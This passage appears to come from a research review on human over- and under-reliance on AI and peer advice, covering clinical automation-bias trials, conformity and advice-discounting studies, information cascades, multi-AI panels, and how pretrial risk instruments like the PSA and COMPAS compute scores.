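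The most artificial feature of these experiments is the AI's high error rate. It was wrong on 30 percent of the test mammograms and 43 percent of the X-rays, and in the Pakistani trial one group received errors on half the cases. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but such rates can distort the results in either direction. People who expect the accuracy of a normal medical product will trust the AI too much and appear gullible. People who notice the errors may become more sceptical than they would be of a system that rarely fails. After only three examinations, trust among the radiographers and students fell from about 4.0 to 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 5.

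Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tested how quickly people adjust when they learn the truth after every decision. They showed 21 written cases to 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each case came with an AI's recommendation, and 11 of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted half the wrong recommendations and rejected 16 percent of the right ones. Their decisions were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent if they had accepted every recommendation, so they could partly tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

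However, their trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the whole series. They accepted two-thirds of the recommendations from a system that was right less than half the time. This is clearer evidence of excessive reliance than the number of wrong recommendations they accepted, because the participants had the information they needed to become more sceptical. The result may not apply to their own work, since nurses do not usually rely on a short written summary to judge whether a diagnosis is correct.

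### Over-reliance and patient care

The studies that compared clinicians' judgements with and without AI show that wrong advice can make clinicians miss things they would have found or suspect things they would have dismissed. This is not enough to show that clinicians in general rely on AI too much, because even a well-informed clinician would follow some wrong advice.

There is also good evidence that professionals can fail to use correct advice from AI. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Half of the physicians had access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent, so physicians who used its answers well should have scored much closer to that. The trial did not measure why they fell short. They may have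 dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model the wrong questions.

Physicians made better use of the same model when they answered first and then saw its advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by a white man for half of them and a Black woman for the rest. After the physicians saw GPT-4's advice and could revise their answers, accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent in the first group and from 63 to 80 percent in the second. The study shows that physicians will accept corrections, but it didn't test whether they would resist mistakes, because the researchers planted no errors in the advice. It also had no group that reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of the improvement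 may have come from taking a second look.

Results from actual care are more encouraging than the laboratory figures. In a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers. The readers with AI support also found a larger share of the cancers present and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. Some of them probably overlooked cancers because the AI had not marked them, as in the eye-tracking study, but the AI helped readers find more cancers than it caused them to miss.

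*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another trial in working clinics, which checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The paper presents this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. The test is well suited to detecting wholesale copying, but it would probably miss a doctor who accepted one wrong diagnosis in 50.

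Long use of AI may also change how well clinicians work without it, which single-session experiments cannot test. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it for routine use, and in 22.4 percent of those they performed without it in the three months after. Differences in patients or season could explain part of the drop, because the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. If the doctors did get worse at working without AI, comparing their results with and without it will make the AI look more useful over time.

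## How people use the judgements of others

The doctors and radiographers in these experiments had to weigh a machine's recommendation against their own judgement. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how well people weigh other people's judgements against their own. Their findings seem to conflict. In some experiments, people repeat an answer that looks plainly wrong, because everyone else in the room has given it. In others, they barely change their estimate when someone just as reliable disagrees.

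Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew a distinction in 1955 that resolves part of the conflict. Under informational influence, a person treats what others say or do as evidence about the truth. Under normative influence, a person agrees with others to meet their expectations or to avoid standing out. A tourist who chooses a crowded restaurant over an empty one is using the crowd as evidence, and could be right or wrong about how much the crowd knows. A guest who joins in praising burnt lamb to fit in may know that it is burnt, and isn't relying on what the other guests know.

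### Conformity

Both kinds of influence could have affected participants in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. A participant sat with six to eight other people and had to pick which of three lines was as long as a reference line. The others worked for Asch, and in some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated the experiment with about 200 students in Bern and compared the result with earlier ones. It used five actors and ten rounds, and the actors answered wrongly in six of the rounds.

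| Experiment | Wrong answers when the group was wrong |
|---|---|
| Asch, 123 participants | 36.8% |
| Bond and Smith's meta-analysis of 44 close replications | 25% |
| Franzen and Mader, no payment for right answers | 33% |
| Franzen and Mader, one Swiss franc per right answer | 25% |

Conformity on this scale is striking for such a simple task, but in every row most answers were right.

Someone who repeats the group's answer may also believe it. People with normal eyesight rarely misjudge the length of a line when the comparison is easy, so when four of them give the same answer, the fifth has some reason to doubt their own judgement. That reason is weaker if the four did not judge separately. They answered aloud in turn, so the later ones could have been following the first.

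Paying people a franc for a right answer helps to separate the two motives. It gives people who want to fit in a reason to conform less, because they lose the franc if the group is wrong, but it gives no such reason to people who follow the group because it may be right. The payment reduced errors by eight percentage points, so some of the conformity was probably normative. The remaining errors could come from people who believed the group or from people who were willing to give up a franc to avoid embarrassment.

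Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment in which Baron and others varied the payment and the difficulty of the task. Ninety people answered questions about men they had seen in pictures, after two actors had given wrong answers. When the task was easy, the chance of winning $20 for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15 percent. When it was hard, the same prize increased conformity. One would expect this of people who want to be right, since other people's answers are more useful to someone who can't see clearly. The sample was small, but Bhanot and Williamson found something similar in 391 people who answered trivia questions online with the most popular answer on the screen. Money made them choose that answer more often.

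Researchers can also let participants answer in private, where they have less to gain by fitting in. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* accepts the logic of comparing private answers with public ones but criticises the usual procedure, in which the participant writes an answer privately while everyone else speaks. This odd arrangement may itself affect what people do.

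How much people conform can depend on who the others are. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a Bosnian replication in which participants conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. Members of their own group were unlikely to be better at judging lines, so the extra conformity seems to come from a wish to belong.

Franzen and Mader also asked their participants five political questions. When the actors all said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72 percent of participants agreed, compared with 29 percent when the actors all said no. The average difference over the five questions was 38 percentage points. The questions had no right or wrong answers, so these figures cannot show whether participants gave the actors' answers too much weight. They are also weak evidence that participants changed their opinions, because participants answered in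 front of five strangers.

### The discounting of advice

Participants in most advice experiments never meet the adviser, so they feel much less pressure to agree. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger reported in 2000 that people in this situation give their own estimates more weight than the adviser's, a habit psychologists call egocentric discounting.

Suppose the true answer to a question is 100. One person estimates 110 and a peer estimates 94. The average is 102, which is closer to the truth than either estimate. If the first person gives the peer's estimate a weight of only 0.3, their revised estimate is 110 − 0.3 × 16 = 105.2, which keeps more than half of their original error.

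Averaging does not always work this well. If the peer had said 106, both estimates would have been too high, and the average of 108 would be worse than the peer's estimate alone. Over many questions, the expected squared error that remains, as a share of the error the person would make alone, is

remaining error = (1 − w)² + w² × v

where w is the weight on advice and v is the variance of the adviser's errors divided by that of the person's own. The formula assumes that both are unbiased and that their errors are independent.

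| Weight on advice | Adviser equally accurate (v = 1) | Adviser's typical error half as large (v = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 51% |
| 0.39 | 52% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 20% |

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.39 across 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Discounting advice this much adds little error when the adviser is as accurate as the person being advised, since the best weight is then 0.5. When the adviser's typical error is half as large, the best weight is 0.8, and a weight of 0.39 leaves twice as much squared error.

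People listen only a little more to advisers who seem good. Bailey and colleagues report average weights of 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested reliable advice. They could establish the true accuracy of the advice for only about a third of their results, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence on whether people can recognise good advice without a label. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* compared 46 people with an ideal user who combined the same information by the rules of probability. The participants adjusted to the adviser's quality, but they gave even a more competent adviser a weight below 0.5.

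An average weight can also hide larger losses of accuracy. Someone who ignores advice half the time and otherwise moves 78 percent of the way towards it has an average weight of 0.39, but keeps 83 percent of the squared error of their first estimates when the adviser is equally accurate. *Own and others’ confidence in social information use* therefore looks separately at how often people keep their estimate, compromise or copy. It also finds that other people's confidence has the most influence on those who are unsure of themselves, even when they know nothing about the others' accuracy. Being unsure is a good reason to listen more to others, but not to favour whoever sounds most certain.

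People cannot all be more accurate than their average peer, so discounting is not justified across the board, even though each person might suspect that their peers are careless. Overlapping errors do not justify it either. If two people are equally accurate, the best weight for each judgement is 0.5 however much their errors overlap, although overlap reduces the benefit of averaging. Bailey and colleagues cite several reviews, including one by Morin and others that covers five kinds of task, which agree that discounting is generally a mistake and that researchers do not understand it well.

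*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* sets out two common explanations for why people discount advice. One is anchoring, in which people start from their own number and adjust it too little. The other is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. If missing reasons were the main cause, advice that came with reasons should have more influence. In the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, however, about as many participants approved of pushing the stranger when a human adviser simply recommended it (78 percent) as when the adviser gave reasons. But a moral dilemma is unlike a numerical estimate, and these participants hardly discounted the advice at all.

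Young children may not discount peers' estimates either. In *Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword*, ten-year-olds gave other people's estimates about as much weight as their own, while twenty-year-olds gave them a weight of about 0.2. The other estimates were always in the direction of the correct answer, so the twenty-year-olds gained less from them. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* offers a possible evolutionary explanation for discounting, which is that people who form their own opinions are less accurate but benefit because others want to hear those opinions.

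### Information cascades

People often see what others did without hearing their opinions, and have to guess their reasons. For example, they may see that a restaurant is full or that earlier buyers passed over a house. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) review the economic theory, mainly from the early 1990s, of such situations. The theory's main result is that people who draw sensible conclusions from each other's choices can all make the same mistake.

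In the simplest case, people choose one after another between options A and B. Only one option is right, and at the start each is equally likely to be the right one. Each person gets a private clue that points to the right option 70 percent of the time, independently of everyone else's clue. They see all earlier choices but not the clues behind them, and they care only about being right.

The first person follows their clue. If the second person's clue agrees with that choice, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out, and the second person can do no better than guess. If people break such ties by following their own clue, the first two choices reveal the first two clues.

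Now suppose that both chose A, and that the third person's clue points to B. There are two clues for A and one for B, so the odds in favour of A are

(0.7 / 0.3)² × (0.3 / 0.7) = 7/3

which is a probability of 70 percent. The third person should ignore the contrary clue and choose A. Since they would also have chosen A with a clue for A, their choice tells the fourth person nothing. The fourth person has the same two revealed clues to go on and should choose A too, as should everyone after that. This is an information cascade, in which the best choice no longer depends on a person's own information.

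| First two clues | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | Everyone after them chooses the right option |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | Everyone after them chooses the wrong option |
| One of each | 42% | The clues cancel out and the third person starts afresh |

A split only delays the outcome, so the share of cascades that are wrong is 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5 percent. People in a cascade are therefore right 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent alone. But if 11 people had shown each other their clues and followed the majority, they would have been right 92 percent of the time, and a large crowd doing the same would almost never be wrong. The hundredth person in a cascade sees 99 earlier choices, nearly all the same, but they carry no more information than two clues.

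Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced. A second person who chose A might then have had a clue for B, so two matching choices are weaker evidence, and about 25 percent of cascades are wrong. The figure falls to 15.5 percent if people follow their own clue when the evidence is balanced. Bikhchandani and colleagues also describe a model by Bernardo and Welch in which overconfident people overrate their own clues, act on them more often, and so pass more information on to those who come later. Discounting other people's judgements can therefore make a group more accurate, even though it makes the individual somewhat less accurate.

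Cascades are also fragile, because so little evidence supports them. One more piece of public evidence may be enough for the next person to go back to using their own information. Real choices rarely fit the model exactly, but Bikhchandani and colleagues give examples that resemble it. Patients waiting for a transplant refuse good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. In the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, judges voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the junior judges from simply following their elders.

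### Whether people follow others when they should

Many economists have run the cascade game in the laboratory with real money. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined the data from 13 such experiments and worked out which choice had paid best in each situation. When people would have earned more by following others against their own clue, most still followed their clue. On average they gave it up only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right, although they should have done so whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker estimated that people in these situations earned only slightly more than they would have by choosing at random.

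In a reply to Weizsäcker, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2013) object that he estimated the accuracy of the clues from the data, although the participants knew the true figure. If a situation arose only a few times, luck could make following others look profitable when it was not, and a participant who sensibly didn't follow would be counted as making a mistake. They simulated players who had correct beliefs and made only small random errors. By Weizsäcker's method, these players made the best choice in 61 percent of the cases where they should have followed others, compared with 88 percent when the true accuracy of the clues was used.

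The working paper behind the reply gives the corrected results for real participants, from largely the same experiments.

| When following others paid better | Weizsäcker's method | With the true accuracy of the clues |
|---|---|---|
| People who made the better choice | 44% | 60% |
| How likely their own clue had to be wrong before half gave it up | 68% | 61% |

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also found that people earned 87 percent of what they could have when they should have followed others, and 93 percent when they should have followed their own clue. They made the better choice 92 percent of the time in the second case, far more often than in the first. People lean towards their own information, but the resulting mistakes cost them little, as does discounting an equally good adviser. In a later experiment with almost 20,000 decisions in a single game, the same researchers found hardly any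 such bias.

The bias also appears outside the laboratory. In *Do we follow others when we should outside the lab?*, Stone and Zafar studied the weekly poll in which more than 60 sports journalists rank American college football teams. The journalists could see the previous combined ranking before they updated their own. They learned from it, but less than they could have.

*Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (2018) reports the opposite mistake. Some participants had better clues than the people they watched. When a handful of those people had all made the same choice, these participants followed them far too often, even though their own clue pointed the other way. They would have done better without seeing the others' choices at all.

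These results may be compatible. People seem to give too little weight to one other person's opinion and too much to a series of matching ones, because they treat each choice in the series as separate evidence. In a cascade, choices after the second matching one add no new evidence.

### When agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

Treating repetition as new evidence is a case of the correlation neglect described earlier. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested for it directly in an experiment published in 2019. Participants estimated a number from several computer-generated signals. In one condition they saw the signals separately. In another they saw one signal and several reports, each of which averaged that signal with a new one. Participants knew how the reports were calculated and could have worked out the original signals.

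Suppose the truth is 100 and the four signals are 140, 90, 95 and 75, which average 100. If 140 is the shared signal, a participant sees 140 and then the average of 140 with each of the other signals, which gives 115, 117.5 and 107.5. These four numbers average 120, because the shared signal now has a weight of 62.5 percent instead of 25 percent. Enke and Zimmermann found that many participants made this kind of mistake, while others fully corrected for the shared signal. Readers face the same problem when several news reports draw on the same agency story.

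Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker tested whether people who learn from each other count the same information more than once. Each participant received a private number, saw all the earlier participants' entries, and had to estimate the sum of all the private numbers so far. The previous entry should already include the earlier numbers, so a participant only has to add their own. If the first three numbers are 3, 5 and 2, the entries should be 3, 8 and 10, and a fourth person with a 4 should enter 14. Someone who added their 4 to all three earlier entries would enter 25. Three-quarters of participants did the sum correctly. The other quarter counted some information more than once, which led to too much imitation but only small losses.

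People often have to judge how good their advisers are without ever learning the right answer. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) examines how they do this. In the first experiment, 46 volunteers judged which of two boxes held more dots, then heard from one of four virtual advisers of differing quality. Half of the volunteers never found out whether they were right, but they still came to trust the better advisers more. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people trust advisers who agree with them, especially when they feel sure of their own answer.

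Judging an adviser by agreement works only if the adviser's errors are independent of one's own. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time will agree with an independent adviser who is right 90 percent of the time on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 percent of yes/no questions. They will agree on every question with an adviser who is right only 70 percent of the time but makes exactly the same mistakes, so the worse adviser will seem perfect. Pescetelli and Yeung found that shared errors distorted participants' trust in this way when there was no feedback. People who learn only from agreement cannot tell how much an adviser's errors overlap with their own.

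### Social influence and the accuracy of groups

The average of many people's estimates is often more accurate than most of the individual estimates, because independent errors partly cancel out. Letting people see each other's answers makes their errors less independent. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested the effect of this by asking 144 students in Zurich factual questions, on subjects such as Swiss crime statistics. The students answered each question five times, and only some of them saw the others' estimates between rounds.

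Students who saw other people's estimates moved closer together, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate. The true value more often lay near the edge of the group's range of estimates or outside it, so an outsider relying on this range would have been more easily misled. The students also became more confident, although they had little reason to be.

In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported online experiments with 1,360 people. They arranged participants in networks and showed each one the average estimate of the people they were connected to. In networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate. In networks where one person was connected to everybody else, the group's average was more likely to get worse.

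The explanation lies in who changes their mind. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people estimate 100, 130 and 160.

| How they revise | New estimates | New average |
|---|---|---|
| No one revises | 100, 130, 160 | 130 |
| All move 30% of the way to the group's average | 109, 130, 151 | 130 |
| The most accurate moves 10% of the way to that average, the least accurate 50% | 103, 130, 145 | 126 |
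| The other two move 30% of the way to the least accurate | 118, 139, 160 | 139 |

If everyone gives the group's average the same weight, their estimates converge on that average, which becomes no more accurate. The average improves if the more accurate members revise their estimates less than the others do, as Becker and colleagues found they did. When everyone watches the same person, the group moves towards that person's estimate, whether or not it is accurate. Social influence can therefore help or harm a group even when the average weight its members place on each other is the same.

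### When peer information backfires

Employers, tax authorities and energy companies tell people what their peers do in the hope that they will do the same. John Beshears and colleagues tested this in a field experiment on retirement savings at an American company, published in 2015. Employees who were saving little or nothing received a simplified form for joining the company's plan or paying more into it. A random selection of the forms included a line giving the share of colleagues of about the same age who were already in the plan, or the share of those in it who were paying in at least 6 percent of their salary.

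Among employees who had not joined and whom the company could not enrol automatically, the line about colleagues reduced saving. This could have been a sensible response if the figure was lower than employees expected. But a higher figure also led to less saving, the opposite of what would happen if employees treated their colleagues' choices as evidence of how much to save. Beshears et al. think the comparison discouraged employees by showing them how far behind they were.

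## Machine advice and peer advice compared directly

Experiments on social influence and experiments on decision aids differ in their tasks, participants and quality of advice, so comparing their results cannot show whether people listen more to a machine or to each other. To find that out, a researcher has to give similar people the same advice and change only its stated source.

### The same advice under two labels

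Bogert and colleagues compared machine and peer advice in the three photograph experiments described at the start, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant estimated the number of people in each of ten photographs, which showed between 15 and 5,000 people. Five photographs were hard, and the five easy ones were enlarged corners of these.

In the first experiment, each of the 530 participants saw advice under one label, either "algorithm" or the average guess of 5,000 people. The algorithm label raised the weight participants gave the advice by 0.108. Someone who first guessed 200 people and was then advised 300 would end up about 11 people closer to the advice if it carried the algorithm label. On hard photographs, the gap between the labels grew by another 0.036. Participants with algorithmic advice also became more confident in their own first guesses as the experiment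 went on, and spent slightly less time on them.

In the second experiment, each of 514 new participants saw both labels, and the gap was 0.069. The gap came almost entirely from the hard photographs. On the easy ones it was 0.027, which could be due to chance.

In the third experiment, the advice was correct for half the photographs and double the true number for the rest. Participants gave the doubled figures less weight than the correct ones, by about 0.11 when the advice came from the crowd and by more than 0.14 when it came from the algorithm. Bogert and colleagues conclude that people penalise an algorithm more for bad advice. But participants gave correct advice more weight when it came from the algorithm, and the published coefficients imply that they did the same with wrong advice.

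| Extra weight due to the algorithm label | Advice double the true number | Correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy photographs | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Hard photographs | 0.10 | 0.13 |

These figures are rough, since the margin of error for the smallest runs from almost zero to 0.12, but they show no sign that bad advice made people prefer the crowd. The coefficients also imply that participants distinguished good advice from bad mainly on the easy photographs. This makes sense, because someone who can't tell whether a photograph shows 1,500 people or 3,000 has little reason to reject either number.

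### What a label can show

The label caused the difference in weight, but participants may have responded sensibly to it. They had only a few words to go on, and could reasonably think that software trained on 5,000 images counts better than 5,000 people guessing, who may all tend to underestimate dense crowds. People who have just struggled with a photograph also have good reason to expect that others struggled too, and less reason to expect it of an algorithm, so giving the algorithm extra weight on hard photographs may be sensible.

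The design also leaves out much of what makes other people influential. Participants read one line about strangers they would never meet, so they had little reason to fit in. We can't predict from the results how a nurse would weigh a monitor's alert against the opinion of a colleague she has worked with for years. The results also don't apply to every kind of question, since advice on the trolley dilemma had about the same influence whether it came from ChatGPT or a human adviser.

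If the label matters because people use it to guess how reliable the advice is, it should matter less when they know the reliability. Skitka tested a similar idea by asking seventy students to imagine flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. In each of 18 versions of the story, the students were told how reliable the computer and the gauges were, then chose which engine to shut down. On average they favoured neither source and generally followed the more reliable one, although some leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. The choices were imaginary and neither source was a person, but the result suggests that people rely on labels mainly when they lack better information.

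### A second person at the same display

A colleague can also act as a check on the machine. Skitka's report to NASA describes an experiment that tested this using the same simulated flights as the earlier study, in which students had followed most of an aid's wrong directives. 144 students formed 48 crews of one and 48 crews of two. In the pairs, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

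Pairs did no better than people working alone. Across all crews, the average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six.

If two people's errors were independent, a second person should have helped a great deal. Suppose each person alone misses 31 percent of the unannounced events, the overall average. Both would miss the same event only 10 percent of the time (0.31 × 0.31), or about 0.6 events out of six. A pair that still misses 31 percent performs as if both members always missed the same events.

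The two people were likely to miss the same events because they were watching the same display. When the aid gave no prompt, neither had a cue to look at the gauges, and when it gave a wrong directive, both read it. Two people may therefore provide little more protection than one unless the second works from different information or forms a judgement before seeing the aid's recommendation.

Another possible explanation for Skitka's results is that each person made less effort because the other was there. She cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals when watching a screen for brief flashes. The co-pilots' arithmetic must also have taken some of their attention. The study can't separate these causes, which need different remedies. Giving each person different information would make their errors overlap less, but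 it would not get more effort from someone who expects a colleague to do the checking.

The experiment also compared three kinds of training. Students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those with the usual training. Telling students that they must verify every directive had no clear effect (3.31), and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each one. No form of training reduced omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000). A likely reason is that seeing a directive reminds trained people to check, but nothing reminds them when an alert is missing.

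Students with a sheet of arithmetic problems are a poor substitute for an experienced co-pilot. NASA ran a parallel simulation with professional pilots, who also made these errors in crews of two. But no pilots flew alone in that simulation, so we can't tell from it whether the second pilot helped.

### When a peer disagrees with the machine

The co-pilots could see only what the pilots saw. A peer who has judged the case separately should be more useful. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in *Does More Advice Help?* with 428 online workers. The workers decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with the help of an AI that was right on 15 of them. Some also saw the judgement of another worker, who had read the review without seeing the AI's answer.

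Seeing a peer's opinion made participants follow the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and did not significantly change their overall accuracy. Participants followed the AI less when the peer disagreed with it, by similar amounts whether the AI was right or wrong, but did not follow it more when the peer agreed.

The peers who disagreed most often with the AI reduced reliance on it the most, although they were poor advisers. They agreed with it on about six of the 20 reviews. Since the AI was right on 15, these peers could have been right on at most about 11, and the AI must have been right in at least about nine of the 14 disagreements. A participant who knew this would usually have sided with the AI. But frequent disagreement shows only that at least one of the two advisers is unreliable, and participants had to work out which one.

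In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave 516 people second opinions that were the same except for being attributed to either another worker or another AI. The label made no significant difference. This is compatible with Bogert's results if labels matter because they change how competent people think the source is. People have less reason to expect a computer to outperform a person at understanding a film review than at counting a crowd.

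Peers can also show or tell each other how much they trust an algorithm. In *The Effect of Social Information on Reliance and Efficacy in AI-assisted Prediction*, Alsobay (2024) let some participants talk to each other and showed others a summary of their peers' decisions. Neither changed average trust in the algorithm, but both changed how much trust depended on performance feedback and on explanations of the algorithm's predictions. Alsobay detected no effect on how well people used the advice. Learning that a colleague trusts a system is useful only if the colleague has evidence about it that the listener lacks, and people who have all seen the same few predictions have little such evidence to share.

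The effect could build up in a workplace where people see colleagues accept an AI's answers but can't see whether they checked them first. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a population whose members learn from experience and from watching each other. When members see others rely on the AI, they check its answers less often, and in some conditions everyone stops checking. This resembles an information cascade, in which people copy choices that carry little new evidence. The simulation shows that people can stop checking under plausible assumptions about how they learn, but it doesn't show that this has happened anywhere.

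### Several AIs that agree

People can now ask several AI systems the same question, and they may conform to a group of machines. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with people recruited on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Participants made 50 yes/no predictions about whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered, saw the predictions of one, three or five AIs with short explanations, and answered again. Each AI was right on exactly 70 percent of the cases, while participants' first answers were right 64 percent of the time on average.

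The table shows how often participants switched to the majority answer of a panel of five after first disagreeing with it. The last column gives the chance that the majority is right in these cases if everyone's errors are independent. The odds that it is right are then (0.7 / 0.3)ᵐ × (0.36 / 0.64), where m is the size of the majority minus the size of the minority.

| Panel of five AIs | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating | Majority right if errors are independent |
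|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 88% | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% | 88% |
| Three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% | 57% |

Participants were right to give more weight to a larger majority. If the errors had been independent, they should have switched every time, so even the 88 percent switching rate would have been too low.

But the errors were clearly not independent. The AIs were simple models trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably tended to go wrong together. In the income task, when participants initially disagreed with a unanimous panel of five AIs, 56 percent of their final answers were right. They kept their own answer in only 12 percent of these cases, so the panel's accuracy was within 12 points of theirs, between 44 and 68 percent. That is far below the 97 percent expected if the errors were independent, so five matching answers were much weaker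 evidence than five independent opinions would have been. Since the panel may have been right less than half the time, these figures don't settle whether switching was a good policy.

Tsuchiya and Baba call the response to unanimous panels over-reliance, but they also report that these panels were more accurate than the participants and that following them improved decisions on average. Following a source that is more likely to be right is not a mistake under the definition of appropriate reliance used here. But with three AIs, participants who had the right income answer kept it only 21 percent of the time when all three wrongly disagreed, compared with 60 percent when the panel was split.

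In panels of three, a single dissenting AI reduced switching in all three tasks, most of all for income, where switching fell from 84 to 44 percent. In panels of five, one dissenter reduced switching for reoffending and dating, but not clearly for income. Decisions were more accurate with three AIs than with one for income (74 percent compared with 71) and dating (68 compared with 64), but not clearly for reoffending, and five AIs were no better than three. If the AIs' errors had been independent, a simple majority vote would have been right 78 percent of the time with three AIs and 84 percent with five.

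People may follow a group of machines because they take its agreement as evidence or because they feel pressure to conform. Some participants said they treated the panel as a majority vote, and a few mentioned pressure, but average ratings of pressure were low. Tsuchiya and Baba gave a further 88 people a three-AI panel with human faces, names and a conversational style, which should strengthen any social pressure. These human-like features made no significant difference to how often people switched. People therefore seem to have treated agreement among the AIs mainly as evidence, although the study had no panel of real people for comparison.

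Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could use many AI agents to create an artificial majority. Anyone can run one model under five names, which is easier than assembling five independent human experts. The matching answers would contain almost no more information than a single answer.

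## How reliable algorithmic risk assessment is

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew the right answers and could measure how good the advice was. A judge can't check a risk score this way, because it predicts something that has not happened yet. How much weight the score deserves depends on how well similar scores have predicted in the past. Criminal justice has the most evidence on this, because researchers have tracked new arrests and missed court dates among hundreds of thousands of people.

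American courts now use these instruments widely. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, reports that only twelve jurisdictions used them for defendants awaiting trial at the turn of the century. By the early 2020s, eleven entire states and 228 counties in other states used them.

### From recorded facts to a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a checklist of nine facts about the age, current charge and record of a person awaiting trial. According to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, the organisation that runs the assessment, these facts produce three results: separate scores from 1 to 6 for failing to appear in court and for a new arrest, and a flag for a higher risk of a new violent arrest.

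Each fact is worth a fixed number of points. Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old for shoplifting while he has another charge pending. He has one conviction for a minor offence, missed one hearing last year and has never served a jail sentence. The table shows his points under the *PSA Scoring Grids* published by NACDL, an American association of defence lawyers.

| Fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
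|---|---|---|---|
| Younger than 23 | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One conviction for a minor offence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 2 |

A second table converts the totals into the final scores. A local policy then matches the scores to conditions of release, such as regular contact with a supervising officer. A PSA recommendation combines a prediction with a local decision about how much risk to accept, so a judge can agree with the prediction and still reject the recommendation.

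The points are based on past cases. Researchers developed the instrument on about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and tested it on another 500,000, according to APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021). According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores and judges, the researchers seem to have weighted each fact using logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes/no outcomes, and rounded the results to whole numbers.

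COMPAS, the best-known instrument, is more elaborate and draws on official records, an interview and a questionnaire. Courts and prisons use it at several stages of a case. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), has published little about how it works, but the company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five inputs. A history of violence, a history of breaking the terms of supervision, and problems with work or education raise the score, while greater age and a later first arrest lower it.

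The software then ranks the result against a norm group of other offenders and gives it a score from 1 to 10. A person who scores 4 ranks above about 30 percent of the group and below about 60 percent. The score is only a rank, so an 8 does not mean an 80 percent chance of reoffending. If the norm group is unusually violent, even someone with a low score may be dangerous. By default the software compares women with women and men with men, so the same score can mean a different risk for a woman than for a man.

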